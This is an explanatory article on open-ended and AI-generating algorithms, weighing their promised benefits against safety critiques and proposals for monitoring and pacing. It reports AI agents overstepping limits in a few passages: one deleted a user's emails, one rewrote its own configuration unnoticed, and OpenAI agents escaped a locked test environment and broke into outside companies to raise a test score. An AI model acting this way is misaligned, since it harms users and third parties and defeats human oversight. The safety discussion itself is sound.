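# The promised benefits of open-ended and AI-generating algorithms, and how they were weighed against the risks

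## What open-ended and AI-generating algorithms are

An open-ended algorithm is a computer program meant to keep producing new and interesting results indefinitely, with no fixed final goal. An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is a program that would produce general AI, meaning AI at least roughly as capable as people, by learning for itself the parts that engineers now design by hand. Both ideas take biological evolution as their model, and largely the same researchers developed them. Existing programs show only some of the intended behaviour, for a while, in some domains. The researchers expect great benefits from the full versions, including cures for disease, faster science and an account of how intelligence arises, but they also say the work is dangerous.

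### Searching without a target

Most machine learning is optimisation. A programmer picks a goal and a score that measures progress towards it, such as the speed of a simulated walking robot. The program tries small changes, keeps those that raise the score, and stops when nothing raises it further. Researchers call this hill-climbing. The usual complaint, which Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) repeats, is that the program can stop at a poor solution because reaching a much better one would require changes that first lower the score.

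The problem is worst when the early stages of something valuable look worthless. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in *Open-endedness*, give the example of a precursor to wings. A program that selects for walking speed discards it because it doesn't make the creature walk faster, so wings never evolve. They use the term "stepping stone" for a result that has little use in itself but later leads to a valuable one.

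An open-ended search stores earlier results, called stepping stones, in an archive. The program picks a parent from the archive, makes a changed copy of it, and tests the copy, recording what it does and how well. If the copy differs enough from what the archive already holds and meets a minimum standard of quality, the program adds it. The program then repeats the cycle.

The results depend heavily on how the program picks the parent. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrites its own code. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring, but gives every archived version some chance of being picked. A version can therefore go unused for a long time and still become an ancestor of the best result, which cannot happen when a program keeps only its current best version.

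### Picbreeder

The best-known illustration is Picbreeder, a website that the computer scientist Kenneth Stanley built with students at the University of Central Florida. A visitor saw fifteen variations on an image, clicked on the most interesting one, and got fifteen variations on that. A small network of simple mathematical functions generated each picture by turning the coordinates of every point into a colour, and the program mutated the network after each click. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to develop further, so the published pictures served as the archive. Stanley counts almost 10,000 images from more than 1,000 users over seven years in *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

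In 2007, on a website where users bred images, Stanley chose an alien face that another user had bred, hoping for more alien faces. Some generations later the eyes had moved down and begun to look like wheels, so he followed that line instead and ended up with a sports car. Nobody looking for a car would have picked the face. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* (2019), he then traced the ancestry of other striking images on the site and found that nearly all of them descended from something that looked completely different.

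Stanley's group also tested whether an algorithm could reproduce finished Picbreeder images, such as a skull, by selecting for resemblance to them. After 30,000 generations, the typical best results were still what Stanley called "terrible", because the skull's ancestors do not look like a skull.

Picbreeder is limited as a model for automatic invention because people chose the pictures. Most possible pictures don't look like anything, and people drew on a lifetime of experience to recognize the ones that did. A program that runs alone needs some other way to make that judgment.

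Stanley and a student, Joel Lehman, developed novelty search, an algorithm that ignores the goal and selects whatever behaves most differently from what came before. They tested it by evolving simulated wheeled robots in a maze, with 40 runs for each selection method. Selecting for closeness to the exit produced a robot that got out in 3 runs, and novelty search did so in 39. The maze suited novelty search, since robots that headed for the exit got stuck against walls, but the result showed that selecting for a sensible-looking score can work worse than ignoring the goal.

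Rewarding novelty alone also rewards many poor solutions. Quality-diversity algorithms, the next step, look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. In an example from Lila Sciences, an ordinary optimiser asked for the best restaurant in San Francisco returns the one with the highest reviews, while a quality-diversity algorithm returns the best at each price in each neighbourhood.

All these programs stop producing anything new, usually within days, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk or places to go in a maze. Stanley and colleagues point out that in nature, new solutions also create new problems. Trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence created an opportunity for giraffes. The most powerful open-ended system would have to generate both its own challenges and their solutions.

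### Novel and learnable

"New and interesting" is too vague to test a system against. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). Under their definition, a system is open-ended to a given observer if and only if what it produces is both novel and learnable.

The observer sees the products one at a time and keeps a statistical model that predicts later ones. ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t, and E denotes the average over random outcomes.

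- The system is novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- The system is learnable if, for every T and any t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Having seen more always helps.

An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable, which means it surprises its observer in ways that make sense afterwards. A noisy television is not open-ended, for one of two reasons. If it shows steady random static, the observer soon learns the odds of each dot being light or dark. Each dot is still random, but later static is no harder to predict on average than what is on now, so the static is learnable but stops being novel. If somebody keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new channel, each switch is a surprise, but the earlier channels give no clue to the next one. A longer history does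 not improve the observer's predictions, so the television is novel but not learnable.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. A stream of aircraft designs may be open-ended for an engineering student, unlearnable for a mouse, and already familiar to an alien with vast knowledge of flight. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off, and Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended only over that period. They do not count foundation models (large models trained on broad, mostly human-made data) as open-ended while the training data stay fixed, because an observer who has modelled the data has nothing left to discover.

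Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object to this definition because an agent could keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness as a property of the environment instead. Their measure is the least information an agent needs about the environment to earn a given average reward, which they call the bit-equivalent of that reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep this quantity growing in proportion to time. A row of ten slot machines is not open-ended, because the most an agent can usefully learn is which machine to pull. Their example of an open-ended environment has infinitely many switches, each with its own unknown payoff, and most of them lose money. There is always another good switch to find, and finding it takes information.

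This objection matters for the promised benefits because the 2024 definition accounts for usefulness only through the observer's choice of what to predict. A system could therefore satisfy both conditions and help nobody. Hughes and colleagues warn that a search through all of mathematics or all proteins might end up exploring obscure theorems and useless proteins.

### AI-generating algorithms and the manual path

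The other idea comes from Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, described most AI research as following a "manual path" with two phases. In the first, researchers discover dozens of building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as kinds of memory, attention mechanisms and ways to explore. In the second, someone combines them. Clune thought the difficulty of the second phase was badly underrated. Components that work well in one combination can fail in another, a machine with hundreds of interacting parts is very hard to debug, and the job might take a dedicated team on the scale of the Apollo programme. The notable attempts until then had combined around six to thirteen blocks.

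An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. Clune's plan has three pillars. The first is to have an algorithm search for the neural network's architecture, or wiring plan. The second is to have it learn the learning algorithm, the rule by which the network changes with experience. The third is to have it generate the training environments and the order in which a learner meets them. Clune considered the third the hardest and least studied.

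POET, a program that Clune, Stanley, Lehman and their Uber colleague Rui Wang released in 2019, was a first attempt at the third pillar. It evolves obstacle courses together with the two-legged robots that cross them. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET copies the course and alters it slightly, perhaps with a wider gap or a taller stump. It keeps the new course only if it is neither too hard for all the current robots nor too easy for them, and assigns it a copy of the robot that does best on it. POET also moves robots between courses, and a robot from another course often gets past a point where the previous one was stuck. POET can only vary the kinds of obstacle it was given, so it can't invent a new kind, such as a door, however long it runs.

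Clune gave two main reasons to expect AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) to succeed. The first was that learned systems have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. Computer vision, for example, relied on hand-designed features until about 2012, when researchers had enough data and computing power to learn the whole system. The second was that evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced human minds. This proves that it is possible but leaves open how much computation it requires, and Clune granted that natural evolution used unfathomable amounts. Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that the AI-GA path was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but expected the manual path to give society more useful systems in the meantime.

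An AI-GA need not be open-ended, because its environment generator can aim at a fixed task. Clune's group built a network that generated training images to teach a second network to recognise handwritten digits. The images were unrecognisable to people, but the second network learned from them four times faster than from real digits. Clune doubted that fixed targets would lead to general AI, but the definition of an AI-GA allows them. An open-ended algorithm also need not produce general AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo meets the 2024 definition of open-endedness because it kept finding strategies that beat players who had studied its earlier ones, yet it can only play Go. Stanley and colleagues had in mind new architecture, music and games as much as intelligence.

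The contrast with the manual path has since blurred in practice. Many recent systems build an open-ended search around a foundation model, which proposes changes and often judges which results are interesting, a role Picbreeder's visitors once filled. Clune's terminology has also changed, and his 2026 essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as two names for one thing. The two ideas overlap, but a search can produce increasingly capable agents that never improve the search itself. Recursive self-improvement is the stronger idea because it requires AI to improve the systems or methods that make AI, with each improvement helping with the next.

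### The advocates

Clune is now at the University of British Columbia and co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that works on self-improving AI. The Next Web (2026) lists Tim Rocktäschel as another founder. He is a professor at University College London and co-authored the 2024 definition while at Google DeepMind. The company raised $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. According to The Decoder, it plans to build AI that improves AI before turning to other sciences.

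Stanley and Lehman, who worked with Clune at Uber, are both at Lila Sciences. Stanley leads a team of nine there that applies open-ended search directly to materials, chemistry and medicine, and uses automated laboratories to check the results. All four researchers now work for companies that stand to profit if the promises come true, so outside evidence should count for more than their own forecasts.

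### From a discovery to a benefit

The benefits of open-ended and AI-generating algorithms depend on a chain of four steps. A program that searches for new drugs, for example, is a long way from curing a patient. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* illustrates the general point with electricity, where people had to discover the principles, then invent appliances, and then gradually adopt them.

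1. The method works. The search turns up molecules that do what the researchers hoped.
2. The result depends on the method. Perhaps a plain optimiser, or the foundation model alone, would have found the same molecules with the same computing budget. The usual check is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system, here the archive, to see how much that part contributed.
3. The result becomes usable. The molecule gets through trials and approval, and somebody can make it at a price that somebody will pay.
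4. People end up better off than they would have been otherwise.

The last link is counterfactual benefit, the good that a line of research adds beyond what would have happened without it. If a rival laboratory would have had an equally good drug two years later, the search deserves credit only for two years of treatment. The same reasoning applies to general AI. Clune wrote in 2019 that either the manual path or the AI-GA path might get there first. If the manual path would get there anyway, the counterfactual benefit of an AI-GA is the time it saves, plus whatever it yields that the manual path could not.

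## The benefits their advocates promise

Advocates make two separate arguments. The argument from knowledge and invention is that an open-ended algorithm would create things nobody would otherwise have thought of, and that an AI-GA would show how intelligence can arise. The argument from suffering is that self-improving AI would lead to superintelligence (AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work), which would cure diseases and end poverty. A person can accept either argument and reject the other. For example, someone who opposes superintelligence might still like a program that keeps inventing new music.

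### Endless invention

In their 2017 essay, Stanley and colleagues describe biological evolution as a single run of a single algorithm, which over several billion years has produced photosynthesis, flight and the human brain, and which still hasn't finished. They hypothesize that nature is only one example of a class of such open-ended systems, just as birds are only one example of things that fly. If so, a programmer could apply an open-ended algorithm to any subject and leave it running.

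Advocates thought this was achievable because a process can be much simpler than the things it makes. Nobody could write out the trillions of connections in a brain by hand, but the process that produced the brain may be fairly easy to describe and program once somebody works out which parts matter.

The second half of the essay covers possible uses, starting with design. People design nearly everything they make, from buildings and cars to the drinks in a supermarket, and an open-ended system could keep producing alternatives in any of these areas. A person might steer it, as Picbreeder's visitors did, or it might run alone while people check its latest ideas when they like. The essay's examples include recipes, personalised perfumes and home architecture. In music and art, where one school has always led to the next, a program could speed up a process people already enjoy.

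The suggestions for mathematics and law are less obvious. Non-Euclidean geometry came from relaxing some of Euclid's axioms and exploring what followed. A program might take a mathematician's axioms and keep finding surprising proofs. People search laws for loopholes, and a program that did the same could show lawmakers cases they had not considered.

Galactic Arms Race, a video game from Stanley's laboratory, generates new weapons based on how its players behave. In a fully open-ended game, advocates say, the whole world would keep changing in new ways and growing more complex, and players would explore it like naturalists on an alien planet.

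Most of these uses need no general AI, and some are modest. But the essay also argues that an open-ended algorithm might be a path to AI, or even the only one, because open-ended evolution produced human intelligence. Human minds also seem partly open-ended, since people invent problems as well as solving them and make art that solves no problem. On this view, a machine that only solved the problems people gave it would lack a central part of general intelligence. Stanley and colleagues also expected an understanding of open-endedness to help explain human culture, where ideas spread among millions of people and become stepping stones to other ideas.

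Stanley returned to the subject in *Why Open-Endedness Matters* (2019), a short essay on motivations and opportunities. It focuses on what would follow if someone could start a process like evolution on a computer, and argues that open-endedness belongs beside AI among the great challenges of computing. Taylor's *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (2020) argued for studying open-endedness for its own sake.

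An endless supply of inventions is worth having only if people want some of them. Stanley and colleagues partly concede this when they discuss how to measure open-endedness. They note that bicycle gears seem like a real innovation only if there are hills and someone wants to climb them.

### How intelligence arises

The section of Clune's 2019 paper on why AI-GAs are worth pursuing focuses mostly on the knowledge they could provide. The central question is how a simple algorithm, under simple conditions, can bootstrap itself to general intelligence. This has happened at least once, on Earth, but nobody can rerun it. Clune quotes the biologist John Maynard Smith, who complained that biologists had only one evolving system to study and could not wait for interstellar flight to provide a second, so they would have to look at artificial ones. Clune makes the same argument about intelligence.

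A working AI-GA would let researchers repeat the event and vary it. Clune wants to know which conditions are necessary for intelligence to arise, which are sufficient, and which merely speed it up. He also asks how likely intelligence is once the sufficient conditions hold, and how often general intelligence follows after narrow intelligence has appeared. The experiments would go roughly like this:

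- A run that ends in general intelligence shows that its starting conditions can be enough.
- To learn whether one of those conditions is necessary, such as competition between the agents, researchers take it out and run the program again many times.
- The share of runs that succeed gives an estimate of how likely intelligence is from that starting point.

The answers would bear on whether to expect intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. Clune also expects them to help explain the origins of human intelligence. That is harder to establish, because a successful program would prove only that one route to intelligence exists, and evolution on Earth may have taken another.

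Another promised benefit is a variety of minds. Different AI-GAs, or different runs of the same one, would presumably produce different kinds of intelligence, some with their own cultures. Clune expects a much wider range from AI-GAs than from the manual path, because engineers can build only what they can imagine and understand. Researchers could even set an AI-GA to search for kinds of general AI unlike any existing ones. Clune compares meeting such minds to an extreme form of cultural travel.

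Clune also sees scientific uses for the variety. Several different minds might make more discoveries than one. Researchers could also take the minds apart, in what he calls "AI neuroscience", and compare them. Features found in all of them would probably be essential to intelligence, while those found in only a few would seem incidental.

Clune thinks the virtual worlds, puzzles, riddles and artifacts that an AI-GA generates for training would be interesting and valuable in themselves. They would start to appear long before general AI, and people would have them even if general AI never came. Progress on AI-GAs would also help researchers who want open-ended algorithms for other purposes.

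This is why Clune calls the work worthwhile even if it is not the fastest path to general AI. If engineers on the manual path got there first, they would know how to build an intelligent machine but not how intelligence arises without an engineer. Clune says people would still want AI-GAs for that reason.

He applies the same reasoning in reverse. If an AI-GA produced general AI first, probably nobody would understand how it worked, and people would still want to build general AI piece by piece to understand it. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." He therefore considers the two paths separate grand challenges, each worth substantial investment.

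The objection that general AI is coming anyway does little to weaken the argument from knowledge, because the manual path would not answer Clune's question. But the argument gives no reason to hurry. Clune points out that general AI from either path could speed up research on the other, so people could wait for a hand-built general AI and then use it to help study AI-GAs.

The argument also applies best to systems that start from almost nothing. Clune's AI-GA was meant to bootstrap itself from scratch, but the Darwin Gödel Machine of Zhang and colleagues begins with a foundation model already trained on human writing. Researchers may learn from such a system how to improve an intelligent machine, but they can't learn much about how intelligence arises from simple beginnings.

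### Relief from suffering

Clune's 2026 essay makes a different case. It starts with parents who are losing a child to leukaemia and people who watch their own parents decline with Alzheimer's disease. It goes on to those who lack healthy food, clean water or education, and to the mass extinction and climate change that people cause in getting what they want. Clune believes that superintelligence could relieve most of this and perhaps end it. He lists the following benefits:

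- the ability to cure all diseases
- great abundance
- the resources people need, without further damage to the planet and its ecosystems
- a personal education for everyone at almost no cost
- exploration of the stars
- entirely new kinds of things that nobody can yet conceive of

Judging by his verbs, Clune is surer of some of these benefits than of others. He writes that superintelligence "could" make it possible to cure all diseases, "should" create abundance, and "will" deliver the education. That order makes sense, whether or not he intended it, because a tutor can be pure software, while a cure has to work in human bodies.

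Zhang and colleagues write that if people can automate the development of AI safely, its benefits will arrive "much sooner". They reason that because the Darwin Gödel Machine writes computer code, and its own design is computer code, a version that is better at programming should also be better at improving itself. They hope that later systems will also improve themselves by training their underlying model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine leaves unchanged.

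The abstract does not name specific benefits, but the argument applies to any benefit that AI will eventually bring. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year and the cure arrives three years early, about 300,000 people escape dying of it. Even a small speedup is valuable if the benefit is large enough. In July 2026, Clune put the chance of self-improving AI at about 10% within two years and 50% within five, according to Schlak's Der Spiegel article *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (2026).

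Clune's company, Recursive, expects its methods to revolutionise every scientific discipline, and on its website it calls the potential benefits to humanity "astronomical". Its chief executive, Richard Socher, had already told Axios in January 2026 that AI able to program AI could automate the scientific method "to basically help humanity" (*Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*).

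In a talk in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) argues that technology has relieved material hardship in the past. His examples are the Green Revolution in farming for hunger, electric light for darkness, and indoor heating for cold. He does not extend the claim to psychological problems. He also borrows the writer Stanisław Lem's argument that as science grows, it splits into more and more specialties, leaving too few people to work on each. To address this shortage, Socher proposes a "Eureka machine" that would make humanity's future inventions in fields from physics and medicine to economics.

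Socher makes the argument from invention part of the argument from suffering. He wants endless invention because inventions have made people's lives better, whereas Stanley and colleagues wanted it largely because it would be wonderful to have.

Lila Sciences pursues the same end more directly, without waiting for AI that improves itself. Its goal is "scientific superintelligence", which its chief executive, Geoffrey von Maltzahn, defined in Brodsky's *The scientific sprint* as the ability to carry out every step of the scientific method at a level beyond human intelligence. When the company launched, von Maltzahn (2025) said in *Join Our Mission* that it would use this ability to solve humankind's greatest challenges. He compared scientific intelligence to a time machine that fetches technologies from the future, some of them seconds away and some decades. In a later funding announcement,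 Lila Sciences said faster science would advance energy, computing, materials, medicine, diagnostics and agriculture.

Stanley calls open-endedness "mission critical" to this goal, and a story from Lila Sciences' profile of his team suggests why. Thomas Sheppard, a team member, once interned at a company that made industrial diamonds. The company used machine learning to improve its recipes and threw away batches that looked poor. Sheppard kept analysing one discarded batch because it was so odd, and its diamonds turned out to be exactly the ones the company needed. An open-ended search is supposed to keep such oddities on purpose. Lila's current projects include searches for new mRNA drugs and for quantum dots, tiny crystals useful in electronics.

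Some of the promised benefits are national. Sakana AI, a Japanese company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, presents its new laboratory for recursive self-improvement as a chance for Japan to return to the front of global innovation. The company also hopes self-improving systems will achieve more with less computing power than the largest models need.

### The argument from suffering, step by step

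These sources each give a part of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Disease, poverty, lack of education and damage to the natural world cause enormous suffering.
2. Much of this suffering continues because people lack the knowledge or the technology to end it.
3. A superintelligence would supply that knowledge and technology, including cures that people would otherwise find much later or never.
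4. The fastest way to superintelligence is AI that improves itself by means of open-ended algorithms.
5. People will turn the discoveries into medicines, food and other goods, and these will reach those who need them.
6. The harm that the technology does will be smaller than the good.
7. Therefore people should build self-improving AI with open-ended algorithms, because it will relieve a great deal of suffering that would otherwise continue.

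Clune states the first, third and sixth premises more or less outright. He states the second only for the environment, saying that people damage it because they don't know how else to get what they want. The second premise is plainly true of Alzheimer's disease, which no doctor can cure. It is less true of clean water, because engineers have long known how to supply it and many people go without for lack of money or working institutions. A defender could answer that superintelligence would make such things so cheap that everyone could afford them. That answer relies more on the fifth premise, and Clune accepts that the least well-off will benefit only if societies completely rethink how they allocate resources.

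The fourth premise is the only one that mentions open-ended algorithms. Without it, the others support building superintelligence by whatever method works. Recursive asserts the fourth premise on its website without qualification, but Clune was much less certain of it in 2019.

However, the argument needs only a weaker premise, that open-ended self-improvement would bring superintelligence forward by a few years, even if it is one method among several. Those years would be worth a lot if the third and fifth premises hold. This weaker premise is close to what Zhang and colleagues say. It also fits better with Clune's belief that somebody will build self-improving AI anyway. If so, his own work can affect only when and how safely the benefits arrive.

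### From new worlds to cures

Between 2017 and 2026, the emphasis moved from creation to the science of intelligence, and then to relieving suffering. The 2017 essay mentions medicines once, in a list between cars and toys, and mentions curing cancer as an example of a different grand challenge that scientists already work on. The 2019 paper's case for AI-GAs does not mention disease or poverty. The 2026 essay does not discuss the origins of intelligence, and the idea of endless new designs remains only in the last item on its list, the things nobody can yet conceive of.

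The authors may not have changed their minds as much as this suggests, because they were writing for different readers. Stanley and colleagues wanted recruits for a field that hardly anyone had heard of, and told them that anybody who could program probably had the skills to join. Clune in 2019 wanted machine-learning researchers to move some of their effort from the manual path to AI-GAs. In 2026 he was answering people who asked how he could justify such dangerous work, and a benefit like new perfumes would not have answered their question. The larger hopes were already in the 2019 paper, which opens by saying that general AI would transform every part of society and speed up scientific discovery.

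The change affects what the promises can justify, because the earlier ones depend much more on how the AI is built. In the paragraph where Clune lists the benefits in 2026, he credits them to superintelligence and does not mention open-ended algorithms. Any superintelligence that people could direct to these ends would bring the same cures, however they had built it.

| Promise | Source | Year | Specific to these algorithms? |
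|---|---|---|---|
| Endless new designs, art and game worlds | Stanley and colleagues | 2017 | Largely, though a superintelligence might also keep inventing |
| Knowledge of how intelligence arises | Clune | 2019 | Yes, if the system starts from scratch |
| A wide variety of minds to study | Clune | 2019 | Largely |
| Virtual worlds and puzzles as by-products | Clune | 2019 | Largely |
| AI's benefits sooner | Zhang and colleagues | 2025 | Only if other ways of automating AI research are slower |
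| Faster science through scientific superintelligence | von Maltzahn | 2025 | Only if open-ended search finds what other methods miss |
| Cures for all diseases, abundance, a planet spared | Clune | 2026 | No |
| Nearly free personal education | Clune | 2026 | No, and it may not need superintelligence |
| Exploration of the stars | Clune | 2026 | No |

The two promises from 2025 are the hardest to assess. Schlak reports that Anthropic says its developers already use AI to write more than 80% of their code, which a company can do without keeping an archive of stepping stones. Open-ended algorithms therefore deserve credit for bringing benefits sooner only to the extent that they speed up AI research more than ordinary coding assistants do. Lila's promise similarly depends on how often a rejected sample turns out like Sheppard's diamonds.

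## The case for seeking the benefits later or by other means

Most critics of this research want the same cures and abundance as its advocates. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is as hopeful as Clune. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still wants AI companies to slow down. These critics dispute that the benefits have to come from AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, or that the good will outweigh the harm if developers go ahead as they do now.

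### Safety before deployment

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents. They call the technology promising and accept that open-ended search is key to problems that nobody can solve by following a fixed objective, but they think it trades control for creativity. Developers can roughly predict what a system with a fixed reward will do, because it will favour whatever earns the reward. An open-ended system has no fixed reward, and instructions that suited it at the start may stop working as it gains skills and its environment changes.

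They build the argument on the novelty condition in the 2024 definition of open-endedness. An inspector who tests the system only once, at time t, will always have something harder to predict ahead. Let h(A) be the harm that a product A does, and M_t the inspector's model of the system at time t. The estimated risk is then

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t],

and a product counts as acceptably safe if this risk is at most some threshold ε. The inspector's approval fails when one product stays within ε and a later one exceeds it.

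This describes a failure but doesn't show how often it would happen, since a strange new product may be harmless. The definition's learnability condition also means that an inspector who keeps watching gets better at predicting. The mathematics therefore supports continual testing more than waiting.

Sheth and colleagues also worry that a system could acquire drives nobody chose, much as evolution selected people for having offspring and they ended up craving sugar. Investigators might struggle to find the cause of a harmful result, because a small difference early in a run can change the course of the whole search.

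Sheth and colleagues' examples, which they call precursors, come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its memory filled up and the software dropped an instruction to ask first. Another set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither agent was running an open-ended search, so the cases show only that long-running agents can lose or rewrite their own rules.

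The paper asks several things of developers:

- Monitor the system while it runs, with cheap automatic checks on everything and closer review of doubtful cases.
- Keep the search near behaviour already known to be safe.
- Limit how much more complex or unusual each product may be than the one before.
- Repeat the safety tests throughout the run, including deliberate attempts to make the system fail.
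- Assess catastrophic risks together with outside experts and governments.

Sheth and colleagues also want governments to require audits of sufficiently capable systems.

A search that stays near known behaviour will miss some of the odd results that make open-ended search attractive. Sheth and colleagues go further and say that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. They do not prove this, and better monitoring might make the tradeoff less severe. They would allow freer exploration in art and games but want slower, more conservative exploration in drug discovery. Under this approach, the endless new designs promised in 2017 would arrive more or less on schedule, while the cures promised in 2026 would take longer.

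The paper does not call for an end to the research. It says the risks must be addressed "before further development", which would halt a good deal of work if taken literally. But in answering critics, Sheth and colleagues deny that they want open-ended development "broadly constrained", and their main concern is deployment where a failure could be severe or irreversible. *What If AI Never Stops Learning?* (2026), from the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, where one of the paper's authors works, is milder still, saying that safety research must advance alongside capabilities.

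Clune would agree with much of this. He has co-written papers on the special risks of open-ended algorithms, and Sheth and colleagues take the idea of a tension between creativity and control from one of them. He also promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and expand its safety work as the technology grows more powerful. But Sheth and colleagues want tested safeguards in place before a system is used, while Clune's essay names no test that a system must pass first.

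### A scientist without goals

Other critics think people can have most of the benefits without building autonomous agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and answers questions but pursues no goals.

The Scientist AI proposal is based on the claim that people risk losing control of an AI only if it has all three parts of agency: intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and goal-directedness. The Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by giving probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, because an agent needs lasting memory to maintain its goals.

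The design has two components. A world model generates theories that might explain the data and weighs them by how well they fit and how simple they are. An inference machine uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. Research would then go in a cycle:

1. The Scientist AI forms competing theories from the existing data.
2. It proposes experiments that would help tell them apart.
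3. People carry out the experiments, or simulate them.
4. The results go into the data, and the cycle starts again.

The measure of a good experiment is its expected information gain. If T is the correct theory, D the data so far, y the result of the experiment and H the uncertainty in bits, then

gain = H(T | D) − E[H(T | D, y)].

Suppose a cancer drug stops working, and two theories are equally likely: the tumour cells pump the drug out, or an enzyme breaks it down. Watching the tumour grow doesn't help distinguish them, because both predict growth. Blocking the pump provides one bit of information if the first theory predicts that the drug will then work and the second predicts that it will still fail. Choosing this experiment requires knowing what each theory predicts, but it doesn't require wanting to cure anyone.

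People could use the answers to develop drugs, crops or cleaner sources of energy. Bengio and colleagues expect science to accelerate dramatically, including in healthcare. They mainly give up autonomy, and with it some speed, since people must choose and run each experiment. They also give up most of what Clune promised in 2019. A system designed to have no goals would not produce a variety of minds with their own cultures or show how intelligence arises from simple beginnings. They do not rule out building superintelligent agents later, but would first use the Scientist AI to investigate whether anyone can build one safely.

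The safety of the Scientist AI depends on how people use it. A user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again, which would turn the system into an agent. A user could also ask how to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues propose that a second copy of the Scientist AI check each question and answer, and block those too likely to cause harm. They add that technical measures would not be enough without laws and treaties.

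Their proposal is also a research plan, and its strongest safety guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit. Nobody can yet say how much of the promised good either it or the superintelligence Clune has in mind would deliver.

### Narrow tools and human partners

A less ambitious alternative is to build many specialised tools, each limited to one field. Bengio and colleagues point out that most scientific research stays within a single domain, so such tools may be enough for now. Their best-known example is AI that predicts how proteins fold. They think people might even operate a narrow agent safely, such as a robot that runs drug experiments, if its knowledge and actions both stay within its specialty. The drawback is that each field needs its own tool, and a tool limited to proteins can't draw on a helpful idea from materials science.

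Advocates reply that narrow tools cannot make the unplanned discoveries on which breakthroughs depend. An ordinary algorithm solves only the problems it is given. A program that searches for molecules to block a certain protein will not discover that doctors have been targeting the wrong protein. In Der Spiegel (2026), Clune says that open-ended algorithms work much as scientists do, because they look for harder problems and learn from each one. Stanley's sports car is an example of the unplanned discoveries such algorithms can make.

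This reply works well against tools that optimize a fixed score, but less well against the Scientist AI, which would choose experiments for the information they would provide and would try to explain odd results. The reply also supports open-ended search much more than self-improvement. Lila's searches for mRNA drugs and quantum dots can keep an archive of odd results within one field without needing a program that rewrites itself.

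Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, want AI to help improve AI, but with human researchers taking part from the first idea to the experiment. They call self-improvement "fraught with danger" and recommend building systems that are especially good at doing research with people. They expect this to speed up AI research and make both the people and the AI more capable. Their approach gives up whatever extra speed comes from leaving people out, but they think autonomous self-improvement may take time to achieve in full. If they are right, the loss in the meantime is small.

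### A slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. They say that AI could help create a much better future, and that companies may be close to automating AI research. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

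They want to be able to slow down, but are not asking anyone to stop now. The Decoder notes that they disagree about much else. They are turning to governments because any company or country that slows down alone may fall behind. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

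In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Current models can do both, so researchers can now study the problems directly. He believes one or two extra years of this work could greatly reduce the risk. He also writes that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", which conflicts directly with Recursive's plan.

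In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely.

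As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company can still use the model in medicine or biology immediately. The rule delays the benefits that depend on AI building better AI, but need not delay those that existing models can provide.

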